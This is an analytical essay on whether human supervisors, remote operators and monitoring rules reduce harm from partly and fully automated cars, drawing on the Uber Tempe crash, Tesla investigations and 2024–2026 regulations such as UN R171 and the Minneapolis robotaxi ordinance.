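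The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

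The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second at this point, in case the detection was false or the operator took over. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. An alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and pressed the brake 0.7 seconds afterwards.

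The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, placed low in the centre console. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap.

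The operator could have taken control at once by steering or braking. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and found that the operator's experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. Less than 20 minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds when the system warned her that it was disengaging, but she received no useful alert before the crash.

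The NTSB identified the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a person who looks down on one lap without consequence is more likely to do it on the next. This makes the NTSB's description plausible even though she had set up her phone before the car left the garage. Recordings from a camera pointed at the operator would have revealed the habit, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched them.

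According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as General Motors' Cruise used two. A second operator could have noticed Herzberg or told the first to put the phone away.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might have received conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system working and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. Uber had relied on a person to do a job that an ordinary production car would probably have done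 better. Having someone who could intervene made it seem acceptable to run the car without that protection.

### Crash records of supervised cars

The Tempe operator was an employee in a prototype. Some of the best evidence about ordinary owners comes from American insurers. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. HLDI examined insurance claims and IIHS examined police-reported crashes. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those prevented by collision warnings and automatic braking. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared partial automation to heated seats, a convenience with no safety benefit.

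These records show whether a car had the feature, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, where there are relatively few crashes per mile, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The studies are good evidence against a large benefit, but they don't show that supervised cars are more dangerous than others.

Tesla has often published crash rates that are much lower with Autopilot, its simpler Level 2 system, than without it. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, examined figures in which the rate with Autopilot was 43 per cent lower. After he adjusted for the types of road where people use it, the rate was only 10 per cent lower. When he also adjusted for drivers' ages, it was 11 per cent higher. His adjustments relied on incomplete data, so the last figure could easily be too high or too low, but most of the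 apparent benefit came from comparing motorways with other roads.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes. In 59 of the crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of these it was visible for at least ten. Five seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, so most of these drivers probably could have intervened but did not.

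The investigation could not measure the probability that a driver prevents a crash, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. Drivers using Autopilot may have prevented thousands of other collisions. But the crashes show that other drivers, not only the careless employee in Arizona, missed failures.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, and identified 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse that part.

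NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the more capable system that Tesla sells for city streets. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports that cars had driven through red lights or into the wrong lane. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA wanted to know whether the cars had warned their drivers and given them enough time to react. If a car stops at a red light and then sets off before the light changes, even an attentive driver may have less than a second to prevent the mistake, so some of these drivers may have lacked the ability to intervene rather than failed to use it. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, and 58 reports among 2.9 million cars are weak evidence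 about the overall crash rate.

### What makes people more likely to intervene

The most common remedy is to monitor the driver. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or block the driver from turning the feature back on.

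In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, yet 28 per cent of the participants still crashed. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not solve the problem either. A camera can establish that drivers are facing the road, but not that they are ready to overrule the car.

Drivers also adapt to the reminders. IIHS researchers followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggering 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64 per cent. IIHS found that the drivers had learned the timing of the warnings and did other things between them, so a prompt response to a warning is poor evidence that a driver is supervising the car.

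In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Locking out inattentive drivers gives them a stronger reason to watch the road, because they lose the feature if they don't. The effect of lockouts on crashes is hard to isolate, because Tesla's recall introduced stricter suspensions and more prominent alerts at the same time.

Training helps more when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated plant with an automatic fault-finder. Those who had seen it give wrong advice during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the danger. Bainbridge recommends regular hands-on control, or simulator practice where that is impractical, whereas car buyers usually get a manual and perhaps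 a short demonstration. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Designers could also create failures on purpose to keep operators attentive. Airport scanners sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a harmless bag to check whether the screener notices. The large difference between constant and changing reliability in the 1993 experiment suggests that people do watch a machine they expect to fail. But a car can't safely swerve towards a cyclist as a test, and Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially increase its failures. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in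 Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, making a car comfortable could weaken its operator's sense of responsibility.

Designs that keep the driver steering avoid much of this problem, because the driver is never only monitoring. George and colleagues found that drivers reacted faster with shared steering, but only if they expected failures. Giving people more to do does not always help, however. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer's advice made performance worse, because the operators still made their own decisions and then had to check the computer's too.

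The most successful arrangement on the road has the machine supervise the human. With automatic emergency braking, the driver does all the driving and the car acts only if a collision is close. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had about 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than the same models without them. A warning alone, which left the response to the driver, reduced them by 27 per cent. Unlike a human supervisor, who can get bored, the machine does not respond more slowly after a long interval between emergencies.

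### How well trained supervisors do

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. A company can select and train its supervisors, limit their shifts, put two of them in the car, monitor them and discipline anyone who uses a phone. It can't do any of this with customers driving their own cars.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash gives this reply some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. In the remaining two, one test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and another hit a parked car when its operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle, which may have prevented a worse collision. The system was still too limited to cope with jaywalkers, so the operators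 had presumably prevented many crashes, but Uber's weak supervision of them contributed to the death in Tempe.

Owners sometimes supervise well too. In a study published in 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 21 Teslas over about 112,000 miles of driving with Autopilot. They found that the drivers generally remained alert enough to take over when necessary. About once every nine miles, the drivers had to handle a situation themselves, such as a poorly marked lane or a sharp bend. Such frequent problems gave them good reason to pay attention. The study is therefore compatible with the claim that people watch unreliable machines, but it can't show how the same owners would behave if they had to take over only once a year.

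Test drivers expect a prototype to fail, but as it improves, they have fewer failures to keep them alert, just like other supervisors. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said that these changes had begun to address the problem.

Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for professionals supervising systems that still fail fairly often, and least plausible for an untrained owner alone in a car that has worked perfectly for years. Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the system if engineers can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

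### The supervisor who takes the blame

A supervisor who prevents few crashes can still be useful to a manufacturer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She compares the way this protects the technology and the company behind it to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

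David Abbink, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea to partly automated cars in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the user to deal with anything the system can't handle. He argues that people's responsibility should be proportional to their real ability to control the system. Simulation studies at Delft suggest that the public judges differently, because people still called the driver responsible even when they knew that nobody could reasonably hold the driver to account.

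TU Delft's article gives the example of Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida on 1 March 2019 when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry that had pulled out ahead of him. He had switched on Autopilot ten seconds earlier. The case is ambiguous because the NTSB attributed the crash to both the lorry driver's failure to give way and Banner's inattention. A driver can have some chance to intervene while using a product that makes inattention likely.

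The Tempe operator also only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented Herzberg's death but was watching television. Still, the consequences were very uneven. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the people who had removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's braking faced no charges. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

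Blaming a supervisor for a crash can reduce harm if it makes other supervisors more careful. This effect is probably weak here, because a driver who thinks the car can handle the road doesn't expect a crash. Having a driver to blame who supervises in name only could also increase harm by weakening the manufacturer's incentive to improve the system. If the driver is liable for every crash, the company saves little by preventing one, so it has less reason to pay for better sensors or a camera that detects when the driver has stopped watching.

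## What rules on human control require, and which of them reduce harm

A law that requires a person in the driver's seat may not require them to watch the road, and a person who must watch may still have too little time to act. Some of the newest rules do not require a person at all. In the model of supervision, a rule can reduce crashes by lowering the rate of harmful failures (f), raising the chance that a human stops one (p), or lowering the rate of harmful interventions (w). Some rules also shorten delays to ambulances and fire engines, a benefit the model does not include.

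| What the rule demands | Example | Status in late 2026 | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver for every vehicle | Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | In force, with an exception for automated driving | None directly |
| Someone who watches the road | UN rule on supervised driving | In force since September 2024 | Failures that a driver could stop but would otherwise miss |
| Someone who can take over when asked | Britain's "user-in-charge" | Passed in 2024, main scheme not yet running | Failures that the car itself detects |
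| Someone at a distance, with local help | California's SB 1246 | Signed, takes effect in July 2028 | Blocked roads and delayed emergency crews |
| Proof that the system is safe | UN rule on driverless systems | Approved in June 2026, still open to objections | Harmful failures of every kind |

### A person on board

The Vienna Convention of 1968, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Since 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system meet the requirement for a driver if it complies with the relevant technical standards and national law. A driver's presence does not by itself prevent crashes, but it lets the police hold someone to other duties, such as staying sober. The two-pilot rule for airliners demands much more than presence, because the pilots also check each other.

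Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who can drive and sits within reach of the controls, but need not monitor the car while an authorised self-driving feature drives it. Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if somebody has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't obtain authorisation by promising that an alert supervisor will catch the car's mistakes.

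When the car needs the user-in-charge to drive, it issues a "transition demand". It must give them enough time to take over, keep driving safely in the meantime, and remain safe if they do not respond. The user-in-charge is generally not liable for driving offences that result from how the car drives itself before that time runs out.

A user-in-charge can reduce harm only from failures that the car detects, because a silent failure produces no transition demand. The best argument for this arrangement is that it doesn't depend on watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly. The arrangement also makes the company responsible for silent failures, which gives it a reason to lower f. For a car with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

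Most of this has not yet been put into practice. ClubAlfa (2026), an Italian motoring site, reports that London's first commercial robotaxis began carrying paying passengers in September with a trained driver on board, under ordinary private-hire licences. Operators could apply to run driverless services from 15 May, but by the end of September none had finished registering its vehicles.

### A person at a distance

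California's governor signed SB 1246 after driverless cars had stalled in the street and got in the way at police scenes. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, companies will have to keep technicians nearby to deal with crashes and obstructions, and tell local authorities where their cars are during a widespread fault. Companies can face fines if a car interferes with emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Anyone who drives a car remotely must live in the United States and hold an American driving licence.

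The requirement for local technicians is the most likely to reduce harm. Technicians can move a car that is blocking a fire engine, though they can't prevent a collision. Thirty minutes is a long time for a patient in cardiac arrest, so the benefit will depend heavily on the response times, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles has yet to set.

The residence requirement probably reduces harm less. A signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel 11,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so an operator across the Pacific would add roughly a tenth of a second to each exchange with the car. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.5 metres in that time, compared with the 28 metres it could cover before responding to a remote command. The operator's familiarity with American roads may matter more than the added delay. The requirement also applies only to people who can drive the car. Infobae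 reports that Tesla has such operators, while staff at Waymo, which was involved in most of the incidents that led to the law, only assist.

Germany has required a remote human for driverless vehicles since 2021. Under its Road Traffic Act, this person, called the technical supervisor, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The best argument for such a rule is that a car will sometimes meet a situation its designers did not foresee, and a person can resolve it once the car has stopped. In the United States, NHTSA may add a chapter on remote assistance to its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

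### Proof of safety instead of a person

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management systems audited, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them on the road. The cars must also record safety data, but none of these requirements calls for a human supervisor.

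The rules come in two versions. One is a regulation under which countries recognise each other's approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object to it, so it will come into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, provided that no more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. The other is a technical regulation that each country must put into effect through its own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

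Both rely on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft used a competent and careful human driver as the standard. Like Britain's standard, it does not specify a crash rate, so two regulators could disagree about whether a car meets it. Minutes published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules depend more on the safety case and later monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

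The best argument for this approach is that it targets f directly and puts the burden on the company, which can lower f in every car at once. Its weakness is that the company writes the safety case, and auditors have to find what it left out. Continued monitoring partly remedies this because it can reveal faults, such as Waymo's failure to stop for school buses, before anybody is hurt. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

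The United States has gone further by allowing cars that nobody on board can drive. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel, as ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports. Zoox still needed state and local approval, and could deploy at most 2,500 such vehicles over two years. NHTSA was also considering a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals.

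Removing the steering wheel reduces passengers' safety only slightly. A passenger who isn't watching the road has a p close to zero, and without a wheel nobody can grab it by mistake. The change affects emergency crews most, because they can't get in and drive the vehicle out of the way. Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) reports that firefighters in Austin, worried about Tesla's Cybercab, want rapid towing and a direct line to a human operator. A rule like SB 1246 is therefore more useful for cars without controls.

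### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act appears to settle the question in favour of human control. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, partly to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

But Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts products that already have their own EU approval laws, including motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft, from most of the Act's requirements. Crewed airliners are not on the Act's list of high-risk products. Articles 107 to 109 instead amend the vehicle and aviation laws, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components.

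Vehicle rules could therefore include human oversight later, but the Act itself does not require a driver in a robotaxi or a second pilot in a cockpit. Even where Article 14 applies, the oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which might mean a control room instead of someone on board. The argument for leaving cars and aircraft out is that specialist regulators know more about braking distances and cockpit crews than legislators drafting a general law on AI.

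### The Minneapolis ordinance

Minneapolis came close to requiring a person in every robotaxi. On 1 October 2026 the city council voted 7 to 6 for an ordinance that was to take effect in October 2027. Under the ordinance, as described in FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*, a licensed driver earning at least the minimum wage would sit in the car as a "human monitor" with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator.

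Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. The council needed nine votes to override him (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). On 15 October, seven members voted to override and five voted against (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), so the ordinance never became law.

CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* reports that Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation. Supporters quoted in FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* warned that a driverless car has nobody to step in during an emergency, and said the measure would protect more than 10,000 local drivers.

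Frey called the ordinance a "backdoor ban", and Waymo had made a similar objection. In the letter printed in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he also argued that requiring a monitor would remove some of the benefits of having no driver. Disabled people had told the council that drivers cancelled their rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and other witnesses said they feared sexual assault by drivers.

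The strongest safety argument for the monitor is that a person can deal with problems that develop slowly and in plain view. A person in the driver's seat could stop for a school bus that the car was about to pass, follow a police officer's gestures or pull out of an ambulance's way. Waymo's cars have made mistakes in situations like these. A monitor would have several seconds, sometimes minutes, to act, and could intervene sooner than a technician arriving by van.

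Preventing collisions would be harder. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a monitor who rode 30,000 miles a year would be in one about every 50 years. Few people could stay vigilant for such a rare event. The ordinance that FOX 9 describes would have ensured that the monitor could reach the controls, but not that the monitor was watching the road.

### What would show that a monitor prevents crashes

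The most convincing evidence would come from a trial in which a company assigned monitors at random to half its cars each day. The cars would run the same software on the same streets, so any lasting difference in their crash rates would be due to the monitors.

If monitors halved the injury-crash rate, from 0.67 to about 0.34, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 70 million miles for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Waymo's whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so the trial would take about eight months. If monitors prevented only a fifth of the crashes, each half would have to drive about 530 million miles, and the trial would take five years.

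A trial in a single city would take too long to be useful. Waymo's cars each average very roughly 1,000 miles a week, so a trial with 200 of them would cover 10.4 million miles a year and take more than 13 years to detect even a halving. Several cities could pool their figures, or a national regulator could run the trial.

Studying what the monitors do would be quicker. Each time a monitor takes over, engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator and estimate what the car would have done if left alone. If the car would have hit someone, the takeover counts towards fp. If the car was in no danger and the monitor caused a crash, the takeover counts towards w. The engineers would also need to find the failures in which the monitor did nothing, because they cannot calculate p from successful rescues alone. Someone outside the company should repeat the analysis, since small changes in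 how the simulated pedestrians behave could turn a near miss into a crash.

Other comparisons would mislead. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of how much harm monitors prevent, because cautious monitors intervene when nothing is wrong. A company's record before and after it removed its safety drivers is not much better evidence, since companies remove them when the software has improved. Motional's change in Las Vegas, for instance, could make safety drivers look harmful only because they were on board when the cars were worse.

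### What a city loses if the fleet stays away

Requiring human monitors can make a city less safe, even if they prevent crashes, when their wages keep the taxis out. Suppose again that 200 taxis would drive 10.4 million miles a year. At Waymo's rate, they would have about 7 injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 39 over the same distance, at the rate in Waymo's benchmark. Perfect monitors would prevent the 7 crashes, but keeping the taxis out would lead to about 32 more crashes a year than letting them run unmonitored.

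Let q be the share of those miles that the company would still drive if it had to pay monitors, with human drivers covering the rest. Let m be the share of the taxis' injury crashes that monitors would prevent, after subtracting any they caused. The requirement reduces injuries only if:

3.77(1 − q) + 0.67(1 − m)q < 0.67

If monitors prevented every crash (m = 1), the company would have to keep at least 82 per cent of its planned miles for the rule not to increase harm. That figure rises to 90 per cent if monitors prevented half the crashes, and 96 per cent if they prevented a fifth. Waymo's description of the ordinance as a de facto ban serves its interests, so a city shouldn't take it as a forecast. But these margins are small, and even a modest cut in service would do more harm than the monitors could prevent.

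The calculation assumes that Waymo's record would hold in Minneapolis, which is doubtful in snow. It also assumes every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, but some trips would replace a bus ride or a walk, and taxis drive empty between passengers. Still, at these rates the fleet reduces injuries if at least 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving.

Protecting jobs is a separate aim, and here it conflicts with safety. If Waymo stayed away because of the ordinance, rideshare drivers would keep their work, but the city would go without the safer cars. If Waymo came and hired monitors, some drivers might get those jobs, but the others would still face a new competitor. A city could help drivers without requiring a person in the car. A bill in Washington, D.C., would charge robotaxis by the mile and use part of the money to compensate rideshare drivers, according to Infobae.

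### A duty to watch that nobody checks

A law can also require drivers to supervise their cars and require nothing more. This duty costs almost nothing to impose, and it may deter the worst misuse, such as sleeping in the back seat. It also lets the police stop a driver they see holding a phone. If a car is already on the road, the duty is unlikely to make its driver less attentive.

It probably won't make the driver much more attentive either. A speed camera can catch a driver who hurts nobody, but without a camera inside the car, poor supervision is usually discovered only after a crash. A driver whose car fails dangerously once in eight years therefore has little reason to fear being caught. The operator in Tempe had a duty to watch the road, and a camera recorded her, but her supervisors seldom checked the recordings.

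The duty can increase harm if a regulator relies on it when deciding what to approve. In the worked example, if a regulator had assumed that drivers would catch enough failures because the law required it, the regulator would have approved the car with the improved system, which was more dangerous than manual driving.

Europe's earlier rule shows that a weak check on the driver adds little protection. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), by an analyst at the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, explains that cars only had to detect whether the driver was holding the wheel. The first warning could come 15 seconds after the driver let go, and the system could keep steering for a minute, long enough to travel two kilometres at 120 km/h. Some drivers also fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

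### Cameras, warnings and forced stops

The current rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is much stricter. It covers Level 2 systems and applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It holds the driver responsible throughout. The car must track the driver's hands and eyes, and it must respond within set times if the driver looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

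| Seconds since the driver looked away | Latest response allowed | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 | An instruction to take control at once | 361 m |
| 18 | The car begins to bring itself to a stop | 500 m |

If this happens more than once, the driver can't use the system again until the next trip.

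The regulation does not apply to prototypes such as Uber's, but the Tempe operator's glances illustrate what these limits would catch. On an earlier lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds, long enough to set off every stage if she had ignored the warnings. Her last look down lasted five seconds and ended about a second before the impact, so a first warning at the legal limit would have come as she was looking up. The regulation also requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances like hers, but it sets no numerical threshold for them.

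Mütze argued before the vote that five seconds was too long. He wanted a limit of two seconds, or 3.5 at most, and cited a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study concerned ordinary driving, and some long glances are less dangerous in a car that keeps its lane and distance. But his case for a shorter limit is still good, because those functions don't help a driver who is looking away when they fail without warning.

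A shorter limit would not help drivers like those in Victor's experiments, who crashed while looking at the obstacle. UNECE admits in the regulation's introduction that the monitoring cannot directly assess this kind of mental disengagement.

Other parts of the regulation rely less on the driver's attention. The car must have automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, and the assistance system must not disable it. Drivers must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the effort of lifting five kilograms. Manufacturers must allow for drivers' reaction times, for instance by limiting how sharply the system can steer. Emergency braking lowers f, while the limits on steering give an attentive driver more time to react. These measures may well prevent more harm than the warnings, because they still work when the warnings fail.

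Nobody has yet shown that the regulation as a whole reduces crashes. At a meeting in January 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the task force replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems. Another proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. Norway's delegate worried that such extensions might bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. Drivers could then more easily forget that they still have to watch the road.

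The best argument for the regulation is that people will use these systems anyway, and drivers are probably safer when they are monitored. That justifies the camera and the lockout, but not letting the system do more, which would need evidence that drivers could still supervise it.

### Caution in a new city

Defenders of the Minneapolis monitor could accept that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Phoenix and still want a person on board during Waymo's first northern winter. Snow hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, and Waymo has no published record of driving in snow. If the cars were dangerous, a monitor might prevent some of the crashes while the city found out.

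Capping the number of cars is another way to limit the harm they could do. The bill in Washington would allow each operator 200 vehicles and delay commercial service until 2028. If the cars proved twice as dangerous as human drivers and each drove as far as one of Waymo's, 200 of them would cause about 39 extra injury crashes a year. The 2,500 that Zoox may deploy would cause about 490. A cap works even if nobody is watching the road, and it doesn't add a driver's wages to the cost of each trip. But if the cars are as safe as Waymo's, it postpones most of the benefit.

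A temporary monitor would be easier to defend than a permanent one. One hundred taxis would drive about 1.7 million miles in a four-month winter. Over that distance, human drivers would have about six injury crashes at the benchmark rate, and probably more on icy roads. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of having two or fewer injury crashes. A city could therefore learn something useful from one winter and let the requirement expire if the results were good.

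But the result would measure the car and the monitor together, so the city would also need independent replays of the takeovers before it removed the monitors.
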